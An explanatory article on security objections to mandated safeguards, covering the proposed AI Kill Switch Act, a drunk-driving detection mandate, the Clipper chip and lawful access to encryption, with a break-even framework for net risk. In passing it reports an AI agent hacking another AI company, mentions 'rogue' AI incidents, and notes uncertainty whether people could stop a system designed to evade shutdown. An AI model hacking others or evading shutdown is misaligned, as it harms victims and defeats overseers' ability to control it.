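# Disputes between safety engineers and policymakers over whether a required safeguard is safe

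## What these disputes are about

In July 2026 two members of the US House of Representatives, the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would require the companies behind the most powerful AI systems to keep a working way to shut them down, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order its use. Critics replied that the shutdown mechanism would itself be a weakness. O'Grady (2026), in *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes*, called it a backdoor, a flaw that engineers put into a system on purpose and attackers then try to exploit. In late November the bill was still in a House committee, and Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before its term ended, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

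In these disputes, a lawmaker or regulator wants to require a safeguard, and people who build or study the system object that it will make the system more dangerous. Such disputes predate AI. American officials faced this objection in the 1990s over the Clipper chip, an encryption chip with built-in government access, and later mandates on other products drew it too. Legislators' advisers, regulators, journalists and voters then have to decide which side to believe. They can rarely examine the system themselves, and the people who can examine it often stand to gain or lose from the answer.

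### The vocabulary

A *mandated control* is a safeguard that a law or a regulator requires a company to build into a product or service. For example, a city might require every apartment building to mount a small steel box containing its keys by the front door, and give the fire department one master key to all the boxes so that firefighters don't lose minutes breaking down doors. Another mandated control is the shutdown capability in the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), under which a company must be able to stop a model from running, cut off its users, suspend a single account or shut the whole system down.

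A *security objection* is the claim that a required safeguard would increase risk, whatever its purpose. For example, if a city requires buildings to have key boxes, a locksmith might object that a burglar with a copy of the master key could enter any building in town.

Many complaints about mandates are not about security. When Senator John Kennedy tried to pass a different kill-switch bill in the Senate in September 2026, Senator Rand Paul blocked it. According to Fox News' *Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI ‘kill switch’* (2026), Paul said the bill was moving too fast and that Congress should hear from the industry and debate the rules first. A complaint that a control will not work is not a security objection either, because a control can waste money without helping an attacker, as a key box does if firefighters cannot open it.

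Real statements often combine these complaints. The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), by a group of lawyers and technologists, argued in one sentence that the switch would fail to solve the problem its supporters worry about and that it would "invite new risks and dangers" for critical infrastructure. Only the claim about new dangers is a security objection. The Semiconductor Industry Association opposed a bill requiring security mechanisms on advanced chips, arguing that the mechanisms were untested, costly and perhaps infeasible, and that they could erode foreign trust in American chips and hurt exports. Readers have to separate these objections before judging them, because evidence about export sales doesn't show whether a chip is easier to hack.

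A system's *attack surface* is the set of points on its boundary where an attacker can try to enter, cause an effect or extract data, according to *attack surface*, a glossary entry from NIST, the US standards agency. Cloudflare's *What is an attack surface?* compares these points to the doors and windows of a house. A key box adds a point to the outside wall, and the master key adds several more that are easy to overlook: the fire engine where the key hangs, the firefighter who carries it home by mistake, and the shop that cuts the replacements. But the term covers only where an attacker could try, not how hard each attempt would be, and a house with ten good locks may be harder to burgle than a house with one bad one. If a control enlarges the attack surface, that is a reason to examine it more closely, but it doesn't settle whether the control is safe.

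A *single point of compromise* is one key, server or office whose capture gives an attacker power over many systems at once. If a tenant loses a door key, one flat is at risk until somebody changes the lock. If the fire department loses its master key, every building in the city is at risk until the city has replaced the locks on all the boxes. Many security objections come from worry about the second kind of loss, which may be unlikely but would put every system at risk at once.

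US law defines information security by three properties that an attacker can damage. *Confidentiality* means that secrets stay secret, *integrity* that data stay correct, and *availability* that the system keeps working for the people entitled to use it. The U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2011) describes availability as "timely and reliable access to and use of information". Dover notes in *FISMA* that Congress kept all three properties when it updated the law in 2014. For a hospital file, confidentiality keeps a neighbour from reading the diagnosis, integrity keeps anyone from altering the blood type, and availability lets the surgeon open the file at any hour.

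A control can strengthen one of these properties and weaken another. A safe that no locksmith can open protects its contents from thieves, but it also shuts out an owner who forgets the combination. O'Grady concedes that the same distinction limits the comparison in the article's title, because the Clipper chip put confidentiality at risk, while a shutdown requirement puts availability at risk. The concession matters because a leaked secret stays leaked, whereas a service wrongly switched off can usually be restored, though perhaps too late for the people who depended on it. Experience with one kind of harm is therefore only a rough guide to the other.

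### Why competent people disagree

An engineer who reviews a control usually begins by asking how somebody could abuse it, since attackers will ask the same question. O'Grady argues that once a company must keep a switch ready, attackers will want it, and defenders will have to guard it for as long as it exists and will fail more often than not. If AI agents help to run banks, power grids and water systems, whoever gets hold of the switch can interrupt those too. The argument depends heavily on defenders usually failing, but O'Grady does not estimate how often they would.

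A policymaker is more likely to ask what happens without the control. The bill came days after news that an AI agent built on OpenAI's models had hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. Lieu also drew a lesson from June 2026, when the Commerce Department used an export rule against Anthropic's two most powerful models because the government judged their guardrails too weak to prevent catastrophic cyberattacks. According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, the order covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended everyone's access until the department lifted the controls later that month. Lieu took this as evidence that the government was improvising with a tool not designed for AI emergencies and had no option between doing nothing and a worldwide shutdown.

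O'Grady and Lieu could both be right. A switch can be a target for attackers and still be better than the clumsy measures officials will use without it, so establishing one claim does not settle the other.

Engineers and policymakers mean different things by "safe." An engineer calls a system safe, or secure, if it keeps doing what its owners intend even when someone tries to make it do something else. A policymaker calls it safe if fewer people are harmed. A locksmith says that a key box for firefighters makes a building less safe because it adds a way in, while a fire chief says it makes the building safer because fewer tenants will die in fires. Each is correct in their own sense of the word, so they can disagree about whether the box is safe while agreeing on all the facts.

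Knowing a control's *net risk*, the harm it adds minus the harm it prevents, would settle the matter. If the city expects the boxes to save three lives a year and permit two extra burglaries, the chief has the stronger case, but perhaps not if gangs can buy copies of the master key. Engineers and policymakers, however, tend to collect evidence that isn't enough to calculate net risk. A security researcher can prove that an attack works by carrying it out once, but that doesn't establish how often criminals will use it. Officials who count last year's fires still don't know how many deaths a key box would have prevented.

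Engineers and policymakers also answer for different failures. Engineers are blamed for breaches, while officials are blamed for disasters that a rule might have prevented, and they can face public pressure. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Lisa Klaassen and Kevin Frazier, 2026) cites a poll taken after a summer of incidents with "rogue" AI. Six in ten US adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI will someday destroy humanity, and half wanted a pause in development. Public alarm is a poor measure of danger, but it helps explain why a legislator considers "do nothing" a reckless proposal, while the engineer who recommends it considers it cautious.

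The disagreement narrows when both sides discuss a particular design. Few engineers object to off switches in general. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) notes that refineries and chemical plants already have systems that halt a process when conditions turn hazardous. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reported that AI companies were already building emergency brakes, though researchers did not yet know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them. Much of the dispute depends on how much a switch shuts down. Cutting power to one chip and cutting power to a whole data centre are both "kill switches", as Feldgoise and colleagues observe, but the broader action may do far more collateral damage. For engineers concerned about intruders, who can trigger the switch and from where matters at least as much.

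### Whether an objection is true, and why someone makes it

When a company or its adviser raises a security objection, listeners tend to ask who is paying. The question is fair, but they cannot tell from the answer whether the control is dangerous. For example, whether a burglar can copy the fire department's master key depends on the key and the people who handle it, not on whether the locksmith who raised the alarm also sells a rival box.

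O'Grady's position shows how easily the two questions can be confused. According to CyberScoop's *Luke O'Grady*, a short author profile, he is a senior analyst at the law firm Venable and at the Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law. The Center began in 2017 inside Venable's cybersecurity practice, according to its *Our Story*, and has the US tax status of a business league. Its *Our Mission* lists a "robust marketplace for cybersecurity technologies" among its aims, and Microsoft sits on the steering committee of one of its coalitions, on cyber operations. These ties are not evidence about shutdown mechanisms, even if they lead some readers to suspect industry pleading. There is also evidence against that suspicion, because the Center has long opposed encryption backdoors, so its dislike of built-in weaknesses did not begin with a bill about AI companies.

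Motive matters because most readers cannot check the claim themselves and have to decide how far to trust whoever is making it. If a mechanic says that a car needs new brakes, a driver who can measure the brake pads can ignore the mechanic's wish to sell brakes. A driver who can't measure them has only the mechanic's word, which the mechanic would have some reason to give whether or not the pads were worn. A sensible driver therefore asks a second mechanic who won't be doing the repair. The first mechanic's motive affects how much their word should count, but the pads may well be worn regardless.

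An expert with a stake in defeating a mandate can also mislead without saying anything false. The expert may describe every flaw accurately but leave out what the mandate would prevent, or a small design change that would remove the worst flaw. Checking the testimony for errors would not reveal these omissions, so the listener has to ask what is missing. Knowing the expert's stake suggests where to look.

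Writers on either side of a technology policy question sometimes treat motive and argument separately. *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI* (2025), an essay on security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, Schneier on Security, attributes a proposal to bar state AI laws to "conservative ideology, cash, and China". It then presents the argument for the proposal, that a patchwork of state laws would slow American companies in a race with China, as something for citizens to assess in its own right. The essay is openly hostile to the moratorium, but its description of the lobbying behind that argument would not, by itself, refute the argument.

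Supporters of a mandate also have interests, which tend to get less attention because the supporters speak in the name of safety. An agency that would administer a control gains authority from it, and usually staff and money. The company that makes the key boxes has a financial reason to testify about fires, and a legislator gains recognition for the bill. Advocacy groups may have a cause to advance even if they have no money at stake. Roll Call's report on the bill quotes praise from Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Alliance for Secure AI, both of which campaign for AI safeguards. All of these people may be sincere, as the locksmith may be. But a reader who discounts the chip makers' warnings because of their exports, yet accepts an agency's assurance that its key will stay in safe hands, is considering the interests of only one side.

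### The steps

Anyone who has to judge a security objection can take it in this order:

1. State the objection so that somebody could check it. "This is a backdoor" is a label. A checkable claim specifies who could do what to which system, with what access, and what harm would follow.
2. Compare it with what happened in earlier cases. Governments have demanded access to encrypted messages, protected copy locks by law and required remote switches in phones, and engineers made predictions about those controls that later events can confirm or embarrass.
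3. Weigh the interests of the objector, and of those who want the mandate, to decide how much their unsupported word should count.
4. Get an independent test from people with the skill to attack the control and no stake in the result.
5. Decide on net risk, which can mean changing the design of a control as well as accepting or rejecting it.

Interests come third, after the claim and the record, because people who have already concluded that an objector is protecting profits, or that an official is grabbing power, seldom go on to find out what the safeguard would do. Starting with the claim and the record also makes motives easier to judge, since people need less trust to accept a precise claim with a clear precedent than a vague warning. Two proposals in the United States now need to be examined this way: location checks on exported AI chips, and government orders to shut down AI models.

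## Stating the objection so that it can be checked

A reader cannot check an objection without knowing what the mandate requires. The text of the bill or regulation is the best source for this, because each side tends to summarize it in its own favor. The main security questions are what the company must build, who can trigger it, whether the user can refuse it or switch it off, and whether any part of the design is secret. Secrecy matters because outside researchers cannot find flaws in a design without seeing it.

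The dispute over a US law on drunk driving strayed far from the law's text. Section 24220 of the 2021 Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act directs the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of car safety, to require technology in new cars that detects an impaired driver and then prevents or limits driving. According to NHTSA's *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2026), a report to Congress that quotes the definition, the technology may monitor how a person drives, measure blood alcohol, or do both. The car itself triggers the limit. It must detect impairment "passively", which NHTSA takes to mean without direct action by anyone in the car. The definition does not require a secret design, and it leaves open whether a driver could override a wrong reading.

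Critics objected to a different control, a switch that the government would operate. Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, compared the law to Orwell's *1984* for this reason, and Representative Keith Self wrote that the government could shut off a car whenever it wanted. According to Kelley Blue Book's *Explaining the Car 'Kill Switch' Controversy*, the law arguably creates a kill switch, since a car could disable itself, but nobody outside the car could operate it. The Dallas Express' *Ready for your next car to decide if you're too impaired* reported that the House rejected an attempt to block the mandate's funding in January 2026. The "kill switch" label remained in use, and McGreevy (2026), in *Joe Biden mandated all new vehicles come installed with a 'kill switch'*, reported that Representative Scott Perry had introduced a repeal bill called the No Kill Switches in Cars Act.

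Some privacy advocates have a better version of the critics' worry. According to Kelley Blue Book, they fear that shutdown technology could later allow remote control, because modern cars already exchange data with their makers' servers. An engineer can check that claim by finding out whether the shutdown system connects to the car's data link, and a regulator who shares the worry can forbid the connection.

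Sometimes the required safeguard has not been specified yet. NHTSA, for example, has not proposed a rule, so nobody knows exactly what carmakers will have to install. The National Academies' *Decrypting the Encryption Debate* (2018), a report on government access to encrypted data, says that a vague proposal is not necessarily bad but may be impossible for policymakers to assess. Carnegie Endowment's *Encryption Policy Key Takeaways*, from a group that included former officials, civil rights advocates and computer scientists, likewise recommends weighing the benefits and risks of particular proposals. An objector facing a vague text can still make a conditional claim, such as "if the rule lets carmakers update the shutdown software over the air, then someone who steals a carmaker's signing key can stop its cars." Objections to the Chip Security Act, the US bill on exported AI chips, also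 need to specify the mechanism, because a location check and a remote off switch would raise different objections.

### Five kinds of objection

Most objections to a mandated control make one of five claims: engineers cannot build it, it gives attackers a new way in, its targets will evade it, people authorised to use it will misuse it, or it will fail and stop something vital. Infeasibility and evasion are not security objections by themselves, but they matter to the decision because they reduce the benefit that has to outweigh any new danger.

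The objection "it cannot be built" can be checked only if it specifies a standard and a date, because nobody can prove that a thing will never exist. One working system that passes an independent test against the requirement's text refutes it. Two reviews that NHTSA published in 2024 found no commercially available technology that detects a driver's alcohol impairment both accurately and passively. In February 2026, the agency still knew of none in production that could measure blood or breath alcohol passively at the legal limit. This is good evidence that the technology is not ready yet, and NHTSA expects it to have a dramatic effect on road safety once it matures. A laboratory demonstration is weaker evidence than it seems that a safeguard will work, because parts that work separately may fail together. The National Academies give the example of a scheme for opening locked phones, which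 also needs reliable tools to verify officials' credentials and to confirm that the law permits each request.

Skilled testers can check the claim that a safeguard opens a new way in by trying the attack. Success confirms the claim, while failure makes a flaw less likely but cannot rule one out. For stolen credentials, the National Academies suggest asking whether the holder could cancel them, whether anyone would notice the theft, and how much abuse could occur before anyone did. Government offices can be victims of theft too. In 2016 and 2017, software vulnerabilities reportedly stolen from the Central Intelligence Agency and the National Security Agency became public. The number of victims also varies. Tricking one person out of a phone password endangers one phone, whereas a legal limit on the strength of encryption would weaken every product that complied.

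The evidence for an evasion objection is whether the people the mandate targets have an alternative and already use it. If a law covers only American products, for example, users may switch to foreign ones or download their own. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank that opposes the car mandate, raised the possibility that drivers would defeat the system's purpose by disabling or overriding it. But showing that one determined person can escape a control does not show that most people will. A lock on stolen phones can still be useful if a few expert thieves get past it, because most thieves are not experts. A control aimed at a foreign intelligence service can't rely on its targets lacking expertise.

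People authorised to use a safeguard can misuse it without breaking in. They include officials who may order its use and company staff who can carry out the order, and their good intentions today are poor evidence of how their successors will behave. Better evidence is whether a second person must approve each use, whether the user can alter the log, and what officials did with similar powers before. The objection is stronger if the power is secret and an agency may use it in an undefined emergency, and weaker if its use requires a court order and is checked by an outside auditor. The National Academies regard any scheme for government access as liable to deliberate or accidental misuse, and want audits that can detect it. But audits usually find misuse after it happens, so they offer little protection if the first misuse does irreversible harm.

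The last kind, failure, can happen without anyone intending harm. Checking it means multiplying the control's error rate by the number of times it acts, then working out what happens after an error. NHTSA counts about 227 billion driving trips a year in the United States. It warns that even a detector that is right 99.9% of the time could make "millions to tens of millions" of errors a year. That range looks too low, because one error in a thousand trips comes to 227 million. Few trips involve a drunk driver, so most of the errors would affect sober people. NHTSA cites an estimate by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention of 127 million episodes of drunk driving in 2020. If the detector caught nearly all of those and wrongly flagged one sober trip in a thousand, almost two of every three drivers it stopped would be sober. The harm from an error also depends on when the control acts.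 Preventing a parked car from starting is fairly safe, but NHTSA warns that stopping a moving car in its lane could have serious unintended consequences.

### A formula for net risk

Once the claims are specific, a reader can put at least rough numbers on them. Suppose a law requires makers of a portable device to include a remote disable function, so that nobody can use or resell a stolen one. The yearly benefit *B* is the number of devices, times the share stolen each year, times the loss from each theft, times the share of thefts that the function deters. The yearly cost *C* is *q* × *D*, where *q* is the chance in any year that an attacker takes control of the function, and *D* is the damage if that happens. The function does more good than harm when the net risk, *C* − *B*, is below zero.

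In an invented example, thieves steal 1% of 10 million devices a year, each theft costs the owner $500, and the function deters 40% of thefts. That prevents 40,000 thefts, so *B* is $20 million a year. If a successful attacker could disable 1 million devices, at a cost of $200 each, *D* would be $200 million. The mandate breaks even when *q* × $200 million equals $20 million, so *q* is 10%, or one capture every ten years on average. If the devices run hospitals and *D* is $10 billion, the mandate breaks even when *q* is 0.2%, or one capture every 500 years on average.

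| Invented case | Yearly benefit *B* | Damage *D* | Break-even *q* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary devices, 40% of thefts deterred | $20 million | $200 million | 10% |
| Devices run hospitals, 40% deterred | $20 million | $10 billion | 0.2% |
| Ordinary devices, thieves adapt, 10% deterred | $5 million | $200 million | 2.5% |
| Devices run hospitals, thieves adapt, 10% deterred | $5 million | $10 billion | 0.05% |

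Different kinds of objection affect different parts of the calculation. Evasion lowers the share deterred, as the lower half of the table shows. A new way in for attackers raises *q*, and so does misuse, if *q* covers insiders as well as outsiders. A failure adds a separate cost. If the function wrongly disabled one device in a thousand each year, at $200 each, owners of ordinary devices would lose $2 million and the break-even *q* would fall from 10% to 9%. If nobody can build the control, *B* is zero.

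An engineer and an official who disagree about *q* only need to settle the disagreement if the break-even point lies between their estimates. Suppose the engineer puts *q* at 5% a year and the official puts it at 1%. Both estimates are below the 10% break-even point for ordinary devices, so the mandate passes there, and above the 0.2% break-even point for hospitals, so it fails there.

Economists call this method break-even analysis, and agencies use it when they cannot put a figure on a benefit or a cost. Legal Planet's *Unquantified Benefits* (2022) adapts an example from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in which a project brings benefits of $60 million and costs $55 million but kills a thousand sea otters. The project is worth doing only if a sea otter is worth less than $5,000. To avoid guessing, Sunstein (2024) writes, analysts can sometimes find an upper or lower bound for the missing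 number, or look at comparable cases that have already been given a value, as agencies do for a human life. Analysts can set bounds on *q* too. If similar offices have lost control of similar keys several times in a decade, a figure of 0.2% is hard to defend.

TSA, the US agency responsible for transport security, did the same kind of analysis when it proposed cybersecurity requirements for railways, transit systems and pipelines in November 2024. It estimated the cost at about $308 million a year and concluded that the benefits would exceed the costs if the rules prevented a few significant incidents or a single high-consequence one. But that figure covers what companies and the agency would spend, chiefly on access controls, data backups and training. An adviser judging a remote disable function would have to add *q* × *D*, the damage that somebody could do with the control itself.

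Specialists in health and environmental policy have studied that missing part for decades under the name risk-risk analysis. The standard example is a requirement to install airbags, which may save adults but kill some children. In *Risk vs. Risk* (1995), Graham and Wiener argued that well-meant and costly measures may fail to deliver the protection people expect unless regulators consider such trade-offs. In *Precaution Against Terrorism* (2006), Stern and Wiener applied the idea to security and asked for an assessment of all the risks that a measure reduces or increases. They noted that the US government had a mechanism to review precautions against health and environmental risks, but none for counterterrorism. In *The Benefit-Cost Analysis of Security Focused Regulations* (2009), Farrow and Shapiro found that security rules had largely not undergone the analysis that other major rules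 do, partly because the probabilities are hard to estimate. RAND's *Using Probabilistic Terrorism Risk Modeling For Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis* judged existing data and methods inadequate for estimating the benefits of a border-document rule, and used a risk model in a break-even analysis instead. A reader who asks for a net-risk estimate may therefore be the first to do so, and should expect a range rather than a single figure.

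### What the formula omits

The simplest omission is the price of the control. If the disable function cost a dollar per device per year to run, it would use up half of the $20 million benefit in the example. Other omissions are harder to express in dollars.

Nobody has a sensible price for some rights, such as the freedom to send a message that officials cannot read. Sunstein notes that US agencies may consider human dignity and fairness without putting a figure on them. In *A Framework for Evaluating Counterterrorism Regulations*, Ellig, Guiora and McKenzie argue that governments should account openly for the other values that a rule sacrifices. A decision-maker can do this by listing the affected right beside the dollar result instead of hiding it in a cost estimate.

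The formula also adds up gains and losses without regard to who gets them. In the invented example, the $20 million benefit works out at $2 a year for each device owner. If the devices run hospitals, patients who never owned one may bear the loss. Legal Planet raises a related problem with rules that help the poor but whose costs exceed their benefits, since a total counts a dollar the same whether it goes to a rich person or a poor one.

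Averages can mislead when the worst case is very bad. A 0.2% yearly chance of losing $10 billion has the same average cost as a certain loss of $20 million, but a country can budget for the certain loss and may not recover quickly from the larger one. Where one theft can expose everything at once, as with a master key to encrypted messages, the worst case needs to be assessed separately. Stern and Wiener also warn that acting only on worst-case thinking can bring dangers and costs of its own.

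Finally, *q* can change with scale, because attackers put more effort into a function that controls 10 million devices than into one that controls a thousand. Thieves adapt too, perhaps by selling parts instead of whole devices. Wiener (2020) describes a shift in risk management from single decisions to a sequence of them, with learning in between. For a mandated control, that might mean trying it on a small number of devices, then re-estimating both *q* and the share deterred before extending the requirement.

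### Comparing the control with a perfect world

Even people who argue about the actual text can go wrong by comparing the safeguard with an impossible ideal. Mothers Against Drunk Driving's *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology Fact Sheet* (2023) stated that the car mandate "will eliminate" deaths, injuries and crashes caused by impaired driving. It also cites an Insurance Institute for Highway Safety estimate that more than 10,100 lives would be saved a year. That would be a large reduction, but 12,429 people died in 2023 in crashes involving a driver over the legal alcohol limit. The Heritage Foundation used a different ideal, arguing that the regulator should strive for 100% accuracy and that even 99.99% would be unacceptable because it would disrupt millions of trips.

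These two positions leave out much of what a break-even analysis shows. At 99.99% accuracy, the system would make errors on about 23 million of the 227 billion yearly trips. If it still saved 10,100 lives, that would be one for every 2,250 errors. NHTSA values a death at about $14.1 million, so the harm would exceed the benefit only if the average error cost more than $6,000. Most people wrongly kept from driving home lose much less than that, though someone stranded in a blizzard may lose more. At 99% accuracy, there would be 2.3 billion errors and the break-even cost would be about $63 each, roughly a taxi fare. Heritage's standard therefore seems too strict, but its concern about accuracy is sound, since NHTSA knows of no technology that comes close even to 99.9%.

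A mandate is best compared with what would happen without it, which analysts call the baseline. The choice of baseline matters. TSA's main estimate of about $3.1 billion over ten years assumed that companies were doing none of the required work already. When the agency assumed that some had partly or fully complied, the total fell by a third. In *Beyond Fear*, Schneier (2003) blames words like "always" and "never" for many bad security decisions, and his questions for any security measure include what other risks it causes. Going without a mandate is seldom free of risk either. Without a key box, for example, a fire crew breaks down the door. Similarly, critics of the AI shutdown bill need to compare the switch with the improvised measures that Lieu expects without it.

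## Lawful access to encrypted communications

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Since the early 1990s, governments have asked technology companies for *exceptional access*, a built-in way for authorities to read encrypted data without the user's key. Officials usually call this lawful access, and critics call it a backdoor. Engineers have opposed it for longer than any other mandated control, so each side's predictions can now be compared with three decades of events.

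### The Clipper chip

In 1992 AT&T announced a device that would encrypt calls on an ordinary telephone. US officials feared that criminals would use it to defeat wiretaps. The National Security Agency (NSA) hurriedly designed an encryption system that police could unlock, and the government persuaded AT&T to use it instead. The Clinton administration announced the result, the Clipper chip, in April 1993. According to *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (Blaze, 2011), the government agreed to buy a large number of the new phones, and companies that used the chip could export strong encryption, which arms-control rules otherwise restricted. The government promoted Clipper heavily, but no law required anyone to use it.

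The chip relied on *key escrow*, an arrangement in which a third party keeps a copy of a key. It worked in five steps:

1. Each chip left the factory with a serial number and its own secret *unit key*. Two federal agencies would each hold half of that key, so that neither could use it alone.
2. When two people made a call, their phones agreed on a *session key*, a fresh 80-bit number for that call.
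3. The chip then sent a 128-bit block, the *Law Enforcement Access Field*. It contained the serial number (32 bits), the session key encrypted with the unit key (80 bits), and a checksum (16 bits), which is a short number calculated from other data so that the receiver can detect errors. A "family key" that all the chips shared encrypted the whole block.
4. The receiving chip refused to decrypt the call until it had a field with a valid checksum.
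5. Police with a wiretap order could record the call, open the field with the family key, read the serial number and ask the two agencies for their halves of the unit key. With the unit key they could recover the session key and listen.

Matt Blaze, then a researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, obtained a prototype card from the NSA that used the same system. In *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard* (1994), he examined how the receiving chip could tell a real field from a fake. The chip did not know the sender's unit key, so it could not check the encrypted session key. It could check only the 16-bit checksum, so a random block had a one in 65,536 (2<sup>16</sup>) chance of passing.

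A user could forge the field by generating random blocks and trying them on their own card until one passed. Each try took about 38 milliseconds, so the average search took 65,536 × 0.038 seconds, or about 42 minutes. Sixty cards working together would need less than 45 seconds on average. The other person's chip would accept the forged field and the conversation would go ahead, but police who opened the field would find random numbers where the session key should have been.

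Government officials replied in NIST's *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper* that this hardly mattered. Citing a figure of 28 minutes from Blaze's earlier draft, they said that nobody would wait that long for a phone call to connect, and that people who wanted to avoid wiretaps had simpler options, such as adding a second layer of encryption. Blaze agreed that the delay ruled out using the technique for live calls, but not for email or stored files. He had shown that users could evade surveillance, but both sides agreed that the flaw did not let anyone read another person's messages. O'Grady and others who compare newer mandates with Clipper can therefore cite it as a failed design, but not as a backdoor that attackers used.

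The repairs Blaze considered would have made police access harder to evade, but they could have created other problems. If a chip stopped working after receiving too many invalid fields, an enemy could disable it by sending noise down the line. A 32-bit checksum would have been safer, since the same search on one card would take about five years. But to make room for it, designers would have had to enlarge the field and re-engineer much of the system, or leave out 16 bits of the session key for police to guess.

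Clipper would probably have failed even with a better checksum. It put encryption into expensive hardware just as software was making encryption almost free, and criminals had little reason to buy a product the government had promised to unlock. A small panel of civilian experts had reviewed the chip's secret cipher, but the flaw was in the checksum. Only AT&T released a full product, and by the end of the decade the government had given up and relaxed its export rules.

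### What exceptional access does to modern encryption

The demand for access returned in 2014 and 2015. FBI Director James Comey asked companies to design in a "front door" from the start, to be used under court supervision. The British prime minister, David Cameron, said that, with a warrant, the state should be able to read any form of communication. Fifteen computer scientists and security experts, many of whom had studied key escrow together in 1997, replied with *Keys Under Doormats* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015), the best-known case against exceptional access. They had no detailed proposal to examine, so they considered what any such system would do to messaging services and smartphones.

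Security engineers argue that key escrow undermines *forward secrecy*. In older systems, a single long-term key protected all of a person's messages, so anyone who stole it could read every message they had recorded. With forward secrecy, the two devices agree on a new key for each exchange and then delete it. Someone who breaks in on Tuesday can read messages from then until the owner notices, but not Monday's. Key escrow brings back the old danger, because police can open Monday's messages only if somebody has kept a key to them.

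Escrow also interferes with *authenticated encryption*, in which one temporary key both hides a message and proves that nobody has altered it. Even if a copy of that key is kept only for reading messages, anyone who has it can also forge new ones that seem to come from the same sender, so a court might reasonably wonder whether a suspect really wrote a message. Designers could use separate keys for secrecy and authentication, as they did in the 1990s, but Abelson and colleagues warn that this would double the computation and create more opportunities for mistakes.

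Their other two arguments concern how people would build and run an access system. Hundreds of thousands of developers would have to add new features to their products, and each feature can interact badly with the rest. Police would normally use these features in secret, which makes them harder to test. The keys would also be a single point of compromise. Engineers usually protect a very valuable key by keeping it offline or splitting it among several holders, as Clipper's designers did, but Abelson and colleagues argue that police want access too quickly for either precaution to be practical.

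The points about forward secrecy and authentication follow almost directly from the definitions, and an official can answer them only by proposing a design that does not store or share message keys. The points about complexity and concentration are predictions whose strength depends on how well people run the system. Abelson and colleagues accept that escrow can work tolerably on a small scale. For example, many companies keep keys to their employees' laptops, and an investigator with a legal order can obtain them from a bank. However, Abelson and colleagues call the benefits to police "at best minor and tactical" without counting cases.

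### Break-ins at phone companies

Phone networks have long had built-in wiretapping functions, so they offer the closest test of the concentration argument. In 2004 and 2005, somebody secretly tapped about 100 phones on Vodafone's network in Greece, including those of the prime minister, senior ministers, peace activists and a US embassy employee. *The Athens Affair*, by Prevelakis and Spinellis, reconstructs the method from technical documents and testimony to the Greek parliament.

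The calls were encrypted on the radio link between each handset and the nearest base station, but they travelled unencrypted through Vodafone's central exchanges. Those exchanges, made by Ericsson, contained software that could copy a call to a second line for the police. Vodafone had received this software in a 2003 upgrade but had not bought the accompanying management program, which would have given auditors a list of authorised taps to compare with the actual ones. The intruders added about 6,500 lines of their own code to four exchanges, used the copying function to send calls to a set of "shadow" phones, and hid the tapped numbers from the operators. Engineers found the code only because an update to it stopped some text messages from arriving. In 2007, Prevelakis and Spinellis found no conclusive evidence that the intruders had inside help, but could not rule it out. In 2015, Greek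 judicial authorities issued an international arrest warrant over the tapping for a CIA officer who had been posted to the US embassy in Athens.

The exchanges had no encryption for the intruders to defeat. The case supports the claim that a wiretapping function gives skilled intruders a ready-made tool. It also supports the argument for better management, since Vodafone had the wiretapping function without the part of the system that monitors its use. Spinellis notes in *A Phone Exchange Rootkit* that Blaze and Steven Bellovin, who also co-wrote the 2015 report, both took the affair as proof that interception systems attract abuse, and that Bellovin stressed the logging and procedures that Vodafone lacked. Abelson and colleagues describe the victims as 100 senior members of the government, which is an overstatement because the victims included activists.

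A much larger intrusion into American phone companies, by Chinese state-linked hackers whom investigators call Salt Typhoon, became public in October 2024. Gallagher (2026), in *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack*, counts at least nine large US providers among the victims. According to a joint statement by the FBI and CISA, the US civilian cybersecurity agency, the hackers stole customers' call records, some information about court-ordered surveillance, and the private communications of a limited number of people, mostly in government or politics.

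The last item came from systems that carriers maintain under the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA), a 1994 law that requires phone companies to be able to carry out wiretaps. According to Nextgov/FCW's *Chinese telecom espionage began with ‘much broader’ aims, officials say* (2024), a senior FBI official said that the Salt Typhoon hackers reached the wiretap systems but did not necessarily enter through them in every case. In two companies, investigators found that the hackers had explored other parts of the network first. The hackers exploited weaknesses in Cisco equipment, and US agencies responded by recommending basic measures such as stronger passwords. Many critics of exceptional access have since cited Salt Typhoon as an example of a backdoor that let China in, which goes further than the official account.

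The hackers therefore targeted the wiretap systems but may not have entered through them. Without those systems, they could still have stolen call records, which companies also keep for billing, and listened to unencrypted calls. But they would not have learned whom the US government was watching, information that is unusually valuable to a foreign spy agency. As in Greece, the intrusion exposed a system for intercepting calls, not a store of decryption keys. In December 2024, CISA advised officials at high risk to use end-to-end encrypted messaging, in which only the sender's and recipient's devices hold the keys. Most exceptional access proposals would weaken that protection.

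The FBI was breached as well as the phone companies. In February 2026 it began investigating an intrusion into its network for managing wiretaps and other surveillance, according to Bloomberg's *FBI Calls Breach of Sensitive Agency Networks a ‘Major Incident’* (2026). The intruders got in through a third party and obtained surveillance targets' phone numbers. Nextgov/FCW's *Suspected Chinese breach of FBI system exposed surveillance targets’ phone numbers* (2026) adds that the reported link to China was unconfirmed. The network was unclassified and held no master key to anyone's messages, but it belonged to an agency that would be an obvious candidate to hold one.

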